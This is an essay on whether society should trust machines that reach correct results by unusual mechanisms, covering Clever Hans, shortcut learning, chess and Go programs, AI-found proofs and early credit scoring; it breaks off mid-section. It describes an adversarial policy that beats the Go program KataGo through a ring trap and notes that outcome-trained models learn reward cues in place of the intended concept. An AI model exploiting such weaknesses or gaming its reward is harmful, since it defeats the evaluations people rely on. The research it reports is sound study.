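# When Society Accepts Machines That Reach the Right Answers the Wrong Way

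## What it means to be right in the wrong way

Some automated systems match or beat people at a task while working in a way that no competent person would. The main cases are chess engines, credit scores, software that reads medical scans, and aircraft autopilots. For each, an institution had to decide whether good results were enough reason to rely on the machine. The problem is older than computers. The usual example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904.

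Hans's owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught the horse to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans added and multiplied, spelled words from a table of letters, gave the day of the week for a date and picked out the wrong note in a chord. Fraud seemed unlikely, because Hans also gave other people right answers when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals and found none. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, though the commission had not ruled on that question.

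Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist in Berlin, ran the decisive tests that October and November. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) compares trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. On numerals shown on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials with a knowing questioner and in 8% of 49 trials without one. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, but 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums knowing the total. Hans also needed to see the questioner. In tests with large blinders, he answered correctly 89% of the time when the questioner was in view and 6% of the time when the questioner was hidden.

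Hans was watching for head movements. Questioners leaned forward slightly to see his hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up by a barely visible amount, and he stopped. Pfungst then tested this explanation by giving the signals on purpose. When Pfungst stayed bent forward to a count of 20, Hans tapped 20, even though he had been asked for 13.

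The share of questions that Hans got right is an *outcome measure*, a number people use to judge a system's results. For a lender, it might be the default rate; for a radiologist, the number of cancers found. The *mechanism* is how a system gets from its inputs to its answer, in this case from a movement of the questioner's head to a count of taps. Hans's score was excellent and honestly obtained, and it would have stayed excellent through a thousand more exhibitions, because the people asking almost always knew the answers. But this means he was tested almost entirely on questions that people didn't need help with.

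Machine learning has produced cases very similar to that of Hans. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that in 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues found an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. Such a tag is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no stable link to the thing being judged. *Outcome-trained AI*, meaning a model whose training rewards the final result and not the steps that led to it, is inherently vulnerable to learning shortcuts because its training rewards anything that raises the score. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) directly compares such systems to Hans, saying that a system may learn the cue that earns the reward without ever learning the concept its trainers had in mind.

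### Three senses of "the wrong way"

People who say a machine gets its answers the wrong way may be making any of three complaints, and each calls for a different response.

The mechanism may be *unfamiliar*, meaning sound but unlike human thought. For example, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that language models add two numbers by representing each as a point on a helix and combining the two helices into the one for the sum.

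A *defective* mechanism works only while some accidental pattern in the data holds. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, examined five collections of recordings used to build software that detects conditions such as depression or Parkinson's disease from the voice. They cut out the speech and trained classifiers on the remaining silence. In TORGO, a collection of speakers with and without dysarthria (a disorder of the muscles used in speech), one version of the classifier scored 0.90 on silence and 0.82 on the full recordings, where 1 is perfect. The silence contained no slurred consonants, and the features that mattered most on TORGO concerned loudness, which depends on microphone placement. The effect was not uniform, and in the unprocessed recordings of one Parkinson's collection, classifiers did clearly worse on silence than on speech. Medical imaging has the same problem.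 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a pneumonia detector that relied on marks specific to each hospital.

Finally, a mechanism may be *impermissible*, meaning that it is accurate but relies on grounds that may not be used. A US lender may not use a credit model that predicts default partly from applicants' race, even if it predicts well. Better test results can settle whether a mechanism is defective, but they don't address this objection.

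An unfamiliar mechanism and a defective one can look identical from outside. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave AI models puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. They also asked the models to state the rule in words. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed collecting the rarest values, sorting them and returning the second smallest. In another, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the arbitrary numbers that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. Both models' rules fitted every example, so the difference showed only on the new grids,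 where Claude's rule gave the right output and Gemini's gave the wrong one.

### The equal-results argument

The case for accepting such machines anyway starts from the fact that a machine matches people on the outcome measure. It then needs four premises, which its defenders seldom spell out:

1. The measure captures everything that matters.
2. The cases to come resemble the test cases.
3. There were enough test cases to support the failure rate claimed.
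4. Nobody has a claim to anything beyond the right result.

So society should accept the machine, however it works. Anyone who grants all four premises has little left to object to. Someone who objects that nobody understands how the machine works still has to identify a premise that fails.

A score doesn't capture everything if two systems can have the same score and a well-informed user still has reason to prefer one of them. Two programs that each miss ten cancers in a thousand scans score the same, even if one misses slow-growing tumours and the other fast-growing ones. A score can also be a poor guide to the ability it is meant to measure. With the grid puzzles written out as text, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right, slightly above the 73.0% of human participants, who had worked from pictures. Yet the best models' stated rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's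 did. With the puzzles shown as images, o3 got only 5.6% right without extra software tools, although a substantial share of the models' rules were the intended ones. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with images. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but Beger and colleagues found that the output agreed with the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. These were 2025 models, so the scores will be out of date sooner than the distinction between accuracy and ability.

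A fall in performance when conditions change would show that future cases do not resemble the test cases. Hans's performance fell when Pfungst kept the questioner ignorant of the answer, and o3's fell when the test moved from text to images. The routine version of this check is *external validation*, which means testing a system on data from places or times other than those it was built on. *Model Science* (2025) describes a recurring pattern in which AI models do worse than first reported when tested for a specific context. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a pass rules out only the shortcuts that the new data happened to break. The September commission, for example, had ruled out the signals that a circus trainer would recognise, but Hans was using a different one.

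Whether there were enough test cases depends partly on the claimed failure rate. A system that fails once in a hundred uses still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a failure, so passing all 300 cannot support a claim of one failure in a thousand. The tests must also be separate cases. TORGO has 15 speakers, and Jouaiti and Ma kept about a fifth of them, or three people, for testing. Many recordings of the same three people can show how well the system works for them, but they provide little evidence about patients in general. The premise fails whenever there are too few independent trials to support the claimed failure rate.

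An empirical trial can't test the last premise, because it is a claim about obligations. The premise is false if a correct result can leave a duty unmet. If a court convicts a guilty man without a hearing, the verdict is right, but he still has grounds for complaint because the court owed him a hearing. In other settings the premise looks true. A chess engine, for example, doesn't seem to owe its opponent anything beyond legal moves.

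All four premises also apply to human experts, who fail them too. But an employer can assume without testing that a clerk who adds correctly for one colleague will add correctly for another, because the employer adds in much the same way. That assumption is not available for a machine that works by an unfamiliar mechanism. The unfamiliarity does not show that the machine is at fault, but somebody has to test what they would take for granted in a person.

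### Four demands called "transparency"

People who distrust an opaque system often ask for transparency. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes transparency as an umbrella term for methods that connect an algorithm's inner workings with its outputs. In public argument, people use the word even more broadly, for at least four different demands.

One demand is for evidence that the machine is reliable. Trials, field records and independent audits can provide it even when nobody knows how the machine works. Pfungst's trials with a questioner who didn't know the answer showed that the horse Clever Hans could not add, and at that point nobody had spotted the questioner's head movement that was cueing him.

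An explanation, by contrast, is an account of how the system works or why it gave a particular answer. It can help with reliability by exposing a shortcut, but even a complete explanation can leave a bad system no better. Durán's example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs. It was meant to tell people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions, and it scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real regularity in the pictures. In Durán's view, neither the score nor a full list of the facial measurements the network relied on would give anyone a reason to believe that a face shows criminality.

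A right to contest belongs to the person affected. It requires a way to object and somebody with the power to change the outcome. An applicant may receive a full explanation of a refusal but have no one to appeal to, while a good appeals office can reverse a decision that nobody could explain.

The demand for an authorised procedure is a demand that institutions decide only on permitted grounds and by permitted steps. A decision made this way has *process legitimacy*, whether or not it is correct. Selecting jurors by lot has process legitimacy, for example, even though there is no reason for picking one person over another and the method isn't designed to find the best jurors.

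An institution that confuses these demands can answer the wrong one. A map of the pixels that influenced one result does little to show a hospital whether a scan reader will work on its own patients. Likewise, an accuracy figure is of little use to a defendant who wants a hearing. Evidence of reliability supports the premises about future cases and the number of tests. The right to contest and the authorised procedure matter only if people have a claim to more than the right result. Explanations can serve either purpose, which may be why they attract so much attention.

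### Reliabilism and the clairvoyant

The equal-results argument has a respected precedent in the theory of knowledge. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that distrusted ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He therefore proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view called *reliabilism*. If the belief was inferred from other beliefs, those must be justified too. The believer need not be able to state the justification. For example, someone who learned a fact from good evidence but has forgotten the evidence may still be justified in believing it.

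Laurence BonJour published the standard objection in 1980, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* quotes it in full. In BonJour's example, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence either way about whether such a power exists or whether he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour concludes that Norman is not justified, since as far as he can tell the belief came from nowhere. Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (2013) reports a further test, in which Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and has to bet on one of the two beliefs. BonJour thinks the rational bet is on Chicago, even though Norman's clairvoyance is completely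 reliable.

In Goldman's later reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), people keep mental lists of processes with good and bad track records. They readily call Norman unjustified, even after hearing that his clairvoyance works, because clairvoyance resembles items on the bad list. Other reliabilists answer with cases that suggest the opposite verdict. In Amia Srinivasan's, a young British woman of Arab descent leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She is right, because she has picked up subtle cues from him, but she cannot name any of them. Srinivasan holds that the woman knows her host is racist. Hans the horse also read cues from a person, but the woman's cues came from the racism she was judging, while his came from the questioner's knowledge and had no connection with the sum when the questioner didn't know the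 answer.

The reply by lists explains people's reactions to Norman better than it vindicates him. This matters less for machines than it might seem, because an institution using a machine can have evidence of its reliability, which Norman lacks. According to Hauptli's summary, BonJour allows that an outside observer who knew Norman was reliable could use him as an instrument, like a thermometer. A hospital with a good record of a program's past results is such an observer. The objection does apply to an institution that relies on a program without such a record.

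Judging a machine by its record runs into what philosophers now call the generality problem, which Goldman saw in 1979. Reliability belongs to a type of process, and the process behind any single belief falls under many types. "Answering sums" and "answering sums put by someone who knows the total" both describe what Hans did, but their success rates are very different. Anyone who calls a machine reliable has to choose a description, and choosing it well requires knowing which changes in conditions would matter. Assuming that future cases resemble the test cases involves the same choice, but leaves it unstated.

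Durán, who applies reliabilism to algorithms, asks for more than a track record. For Durán, a reliable algorithm tends to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and the grounds for calling it reliable include how people specified, coded and maintained it, how it fits established scientific practice, and how the relevant experts have judged it. Such reliability gives a user what *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls defeasible reasons to act on an output, which further evidence can override. It helps less when a doctor and a program disagree about a patient. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that reliabilism settles such a conflict only where one side is demonstrably more reliable. The equal-results argument assumes only that the machine equals the doctor, and in that case reliabilism gives no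 rule for deciding which of them should give way.

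## Chess engines and computer proofs, where results can be checked directly

Chess is the easiest case for the equal-results argument. If matching people on results is ever enough, it should be enough here, because the goal is to win, the rules never change, an engine can play thousands of test games overnight, and a player's only obligation to an opponent is to make legal moves. Engines are also plainly unlike the people they beat.

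### How three engines choose a move

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. It took its first moves from an opening library that its team had prepared with grandmasters. After that it searched through its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a depth of about twelve turns, following some forcing lines much further. It scored the position at the end of each line by adding up points for roughly 8,000 features, such as an exposed king or a rook on an open file. Then it worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would always choose its best move, and played the move with the highest resulting score.

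Searching every line this way would take far too long. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve turns ahead means examining 35¹², or about 3.4 billion billion, positions. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* that it averaged 126 million positions a second during the match. At that speed, the full search would have taken some 850 years. A technique called alpha-beta pruning makes a twelve-turn search feasible. Suppose the program has found that move A leads to an equal game at worst, and the first reply it examines to move B wins the opponent a rook. It can reject B without examining any other reply. If the program examines moves in the ideal order, it needs to search only about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, positions, which would take about half a minute.

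Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers have developed since 2008, uses the same kind of search on an ordinary computer. It discards unpromising lines far more aggressively than Deep Blue did, so it searches the remaining lines much deeper. Since 2020 a small neural network has scored the positions it reaches. The network learned from positions that earlier engine searches had scored. It is fast because one move changes only a few of its inputs, and the program recalculates only what depends on them.

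AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, started with the rules and no human games. Its neural network takes in a position and estimates who will win and how likely each legal move is to be worth playing. To choose a move, AlphaZero simulates many lines from the current position, at each step following the move with the highest value of Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n). Here Q is the average result of the lines that have gone through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N and n are the numbers of visits to the position and the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as visits to the move increase. AlphaZero then plays the move it visited most. In training it played itself, and after each batch of games a training algorithm adjusted the network to better predict the winners and the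 search's choices.

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It then played 1,000 games against the Stockfish of the time, winning 155 and losing 6. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish.

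Even at 60,000 positions a second, AlphaZero examines far more positions than a grandmaster does. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud about a position, and described the results in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1965). The players looked at a few dozen positions over several minutes. Grandmasters did not search noticeably more than strong club players, but they considered better moves. They could also rebuild a position from a real game almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds, which suggests that they recognised familiar patterns where weaker players saw separate pieces. AlphaZero's network does something a little like this when it proposes moves, while Deep Blue had almost nothing of the kind.

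### What players wanted from engines

Many researchers had hoped that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would explain how people think. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained in *AI as Sport* (1997) that it had not. Researchers had long called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy compared computer chess to a genetics in which researchers spent their careers breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced very fast flies and a little science.

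This is a fair complaint about a research programme, but chess players wanted to know whether a move was good, and had never asked for a theory of thought. An engine's suggestions are unusually easy to test. A player who distrusts one can put it on the board, try every reply that looks dangerous, and see how the engine responds. Usually the point of the move becomes clear after a few turns. If it doesn't, the player can still watch the engine win from that position against any opponent. Professionals now routinely prepare with engines, and Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced his style.

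When seven or fewer pieces remain on the board, nobody has to trust a chess engine's judgment. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to build tables that give the best result either side can force from every such position. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves. The results are provably correct, even though grandmasters who have played through these wins can't say what most of the moves are for.

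The complaint that machine chess teaches people nothing has also weakened. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that grandmasters did not have, and to teach them those ideas. They compared the lines AlphaZero preferred with the lines it rejected, and treated directions in the network's internal numbers that separated the two as candidate concepts. They kept a concept only if training on examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions, and if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's own games than of a collection of human games.

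Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles built from these concepts, at first unaided. Next they saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the final puzzles than on the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, and the player who gained the most had begun with no correct answers. The evidence is thin, because each stage had only a dozen or so puzzles and there was no comparison group. A correct answer also meant AlphaZero's answer, so the players may partly have learned to expect strange moves. Still, some of the best players in the world learned something from examples alone.

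### Where a good move is still cheating

In July 2019 somebody photographed the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament in Strasbourg. FIDE, the international chess federation, banned him for six years and took away his title. Its laws forbid players to use any outside source of advice during a game. Nobody argued that the phone had given him bad moves, but better advice makes this offence worse.

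Correspondence chess, in which opponents send each other moves over months, has mostly accepted engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets its players use them, and could hardly stop them from doing so at home. Players now compete by steering the software, deciding which lines deserve another week of computing. Most games at the top are now draws. Other organisers, such as Chess.com with its slow "daily" games, allow opening books but ban engines, so a player can be banned there for playing an engine's move that would be legal in a federation game.

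The difference is in what each contest is meant to test. A tournament game over the board tests what two people can do unaided. Both have agreed to play on that basis, so each is entitled to an opponent who plays without help. Kasparov made a similar objection to Deep Blue. After losing the second game in 1997, he suggested that a person had intervened, because one quiet move looked too human for a computer. No evidence of that has emerged, but if he had been right, the match would have been worthless as a test of the machine, however good the move was.

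### A losing strategy that beat a superhuman Go program

A program with a near-perfect record can still have a serious weakness, even in a game with fixed rules. KataGo is a free program for Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. It learned by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did, and it plays far better than any human professional.

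Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched much longer, simulating ten million lines per move. Yet the attacker is so weak at Go that ordinary amateurs beat it.

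The attacker builds a small living group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe until it can no longer be saved, and the attacker captures dozens of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

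KataGo had played tens of millions of games by then, but nearly all were against opponents trying to play good Go, and good players seldom let such rings arise. Its win rate was accurate for those opponents but nearly useless for predicting results against someone looking for a weakness. Testing assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, and that assumption failed once an opponent had a reason to play differently.

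*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the attack. For the first, KataGo's developers had added positions with such rings to its training. For the second, the researchers ran repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other's latest version. For the third, they trained a new Go program that used a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was at fault. The first two defences protected against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. Most of the successful attacks were again variations on the ring.

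KataGo can lose a game because it fails to see that a surrounded ring of stones is in danger, which a child who had just learned the rules could see. This suggests that KataGo never learned the general idea of a group's survival, although its results seemed to imply that it had, and that patching it case by case did not teach it the idea either.

### The four-colour theorem

A Go program's record is always a sample of games, so the program could still fail in a later one. A correct mathematical proof covers every case, so nobody needs to ask whether future cases will resemble past ones, and two of the four premises become unnecessary.

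In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. This four-colour theorem was the first famous theorem whose proof depended on a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed, largely by hand, that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that if four colours are enough for the rest of the map, they are enough for the whole. The rest is smaller, so four colours are enough for it and therefore for the whole map. This contradicts the supposition, so no map needs five colours. The computer's part took about 1,200 hours, and no person could repeat it.

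The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof, going through each step to see for herself that it held. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. After proving many things in the ordinary way, Simon begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for anybody to check, and the others come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to the computer had the same form. The theorem might well be true, but the grounds for believing it were partly empirical, like those for trusting a laboratory instrument. Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveying isn't part of what a proof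 is. On that view, a better way of checking would answer the objection.

Later events supported Teller on this point. The error that worried mathematicians in the early 1980s was in the part done by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a simpler proof in 1997, with 633 arrangements, though it too relied on a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, working with Benjamin Werner, put the entire argument into Coq, a program that checks proofs, including both the reasoning people had done on paper and the long calculation. Anyone who doubted the result now had to doubt Coq's small set of logical rules rather than a special-purpose program from 1976.

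### What the check on the Riemann proof guarantees

The largest test of this approach came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than all the Lean people had ever written. No paper in English accompanied it.

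Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A small core program, the kernel, tests each step against fixed rules of inference and rejects the proof if any step fails. This makes Lean stricter than a human referee. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example from a standard textbook proof that needs a certain quantity to be less than 1, which isn't true for short inputs. People writing the proof on paper dismiss this exception, but in Lean they have to handle the short inputs separately.

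The kernel's verdict does not depend on who or what wrote the steps. The author could be a genius or a program trying things at random, and the accepted proof would be equally valid. A proof checker therefore removes the usual reason for caring about an unfamiliar mechanism, which is that it might be a defective one. (It also lets a program mark an AI's answers during training.)

Only a few ways to be fooled remain. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked for these and certified the proof as correct within a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A valid proof can prove the wrong thing if a definition is badly written, so the communities used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the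 code and obtained the same file. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, assuming ordinary set theory, never to accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

In a separate check, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on without an error.

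The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), wrote before the certification that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. That is true, as it is of any long proof. But human referees get tired and skip steps, and the experts who read a famous proof often share a blind spot. The evidence for this proof is better than for most theorems in the journals. Anyone with enough computing power can test the file containing Alpöge's proof, whereas Simon the Martian asked for trust.

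### Correct and not understood

Certainty did not settle the argument among mathematicians, which had begun two months earlier. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a declaration. Terence Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a landmark because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them. The medallists feared that the mass production of true-or-false verdicts would cut this process off. Tao's signature carried some weight because he had appeared in a promotional video for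 OpenAI only months before, as Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

The medallists deny the first premise of the equal-results argument. "Is the theorem proved?" was a good outcome measure while people did the proving, because insight came with the answer. The Riemann proof gave the answer without the insight. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard on the result: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Nobody had a version short enough to hold in the mind, which would show the few ideas the proof depends on. Buzzard's remark is still odd, because the 17 million lines of Lean contain every step of the reasoning, all open to inspection. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who isn't a mathematician, offers the impression that Claude's approach resembles Deep Blue's brute-force search. McCarthy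 made the same complaint about chess, but now mathematicians are making it about their own field.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, replies that mathematicians have always differed over whether understanding or solving problems comes first. Some want understanding and treat problems as a way to get it, while others want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is what matters but points out that universities adopted the faulty measure before any AI company did, because they have long hired and promoted people by counting their papers.

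Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in the other response that mathematicians routinely build on theorems they have never fully understood, and that a verified machine proof gives them more to build on. He is right about people who only use a theorem. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis held. Alpöge's proof covers the version of the hypothesis that Miller needed, so the test is now guaranteed to be correct, and a programmer who relies on it loses nothing by not knowing why. The first premise is therefore true for that programmer but false for a number theorist who hoped the proof would explain the primes, though both accept the theorem.

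The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, has so far treated a proof's correctness and people's understanding of it as separate matters. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and then described an arduous journey still to come, to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The institute's rules date from a time when computer checking was far less developed, but it says that their principles still hold, and that these concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It accepts the proof as a formally verified result and has not refused the prize, but it is waiting for people to understand the proof.

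The Association for Human Mathematics also objects that nobody can reasonably claim to be responsible for the document, and no amount of understanding would fully meet that objection. The medallists similarly say that rushed announcements leave out the earlier work on which a result depends, and they raise the question of plagiarism. Even a flawless proof can fail to credit the person whose idea it uses. Both objections concern what mathematicians owe one another, so they bear on the fourth premise.

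### Understanding that comes afterwards

The best reply to the medallists is that understanding can come after a proof, as it often has with human proofs. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he checked every step of an early manuscript by Johan Håstad, but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof. Fortnow also gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about how little of a proof one needs to read to check it. Irit Dinur found a much clearer proof more than a decade later.

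In autumn 2026 the same thing happened in days. The *exponential time hypothesis* concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, meaning that each would need at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In late October OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), appeared on a preprint site that labels papers by how far people have understood them, and its label reads "Human understanding: some parts".

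By 28 October, when Computational Complexity published *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof. Both proofs used a slower algorithm to make the argument simpler, and Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained proof in 18 pages. In a note reproduced in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), they say that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out constructions, but that the main ideas behind the constructions are their own. People thus kept working on the problem after the machine's result, which showed that a proof existed and helped them look for a better one.

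The Riemann proof is much further from that point. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had let it grow partly as a joke and expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. It passed every check, according to Rubinstein. This version is easier to study, but it is still code. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne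 talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

Both results are famous enough that experts dropped other work to study them. OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 712 papers, and most will not be studied by an expert like O'Donnell. Tao has argued, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it, so that a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Mazor and Pass found that AI can help with digesting proofs too. But a checker can certify a proof in a day without anyone having learned from it, and mathematicians currently have no comparable test for whether they have understood one.

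## How credit scoring replaced the loan officer's judgment

A lender learns whether a borrower was a good risk only months or years after making the loan, and it never learns this about the people it refused, so nobody can check a loan decision the way Lean checks a proof. Even so, between the late 1950s and the 1990s, most American lenders stopped relying on an officer's opinion of each applicant and started scoring applicants by adding up points.

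The loan officer's job was to judge the "three C's" of credit, which *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (Durand, 1941) lists as character, capacity and capital. David Durand, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, was the first to test such judgments statistically. He gathered about 7,200 past loans from 37 lenders to see how good borrowers differed from bad ones (Durand, 1941, *Scope and Purpose of the Study*). Stable employment scored highest, leaving income aside, among the facts that 126 bankers said they relied on.

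Loan records gave the bankers' view modest support. At one New England bank, whose loans Durand analyses in *How Risks Can Be Studied* (1941), 45.5% of the good borrowers had spent ten years or more in their occupation, against 22.0% of the bad ones. If the bank had refused everyone with less than ten years, it would have avoided 78% of its bad loans but lost 54.5% of its good ones. Most of the other facts Durand tested separated the two groups less well, so a lender who wanted to use them needed a way to combine several weak signs into one decision.

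### From ledger cards to credit cards

William Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded Fair Isaac in California in 1956 and soon began selling credit scoring systems to lenders. Poon (2012) recounts in *What Lenders See* that they wrote to 50 of the country's largest consumer lenders and got one reply, from a finance company in St. Louis. By 1958 that company was using the first commercial scorecards.

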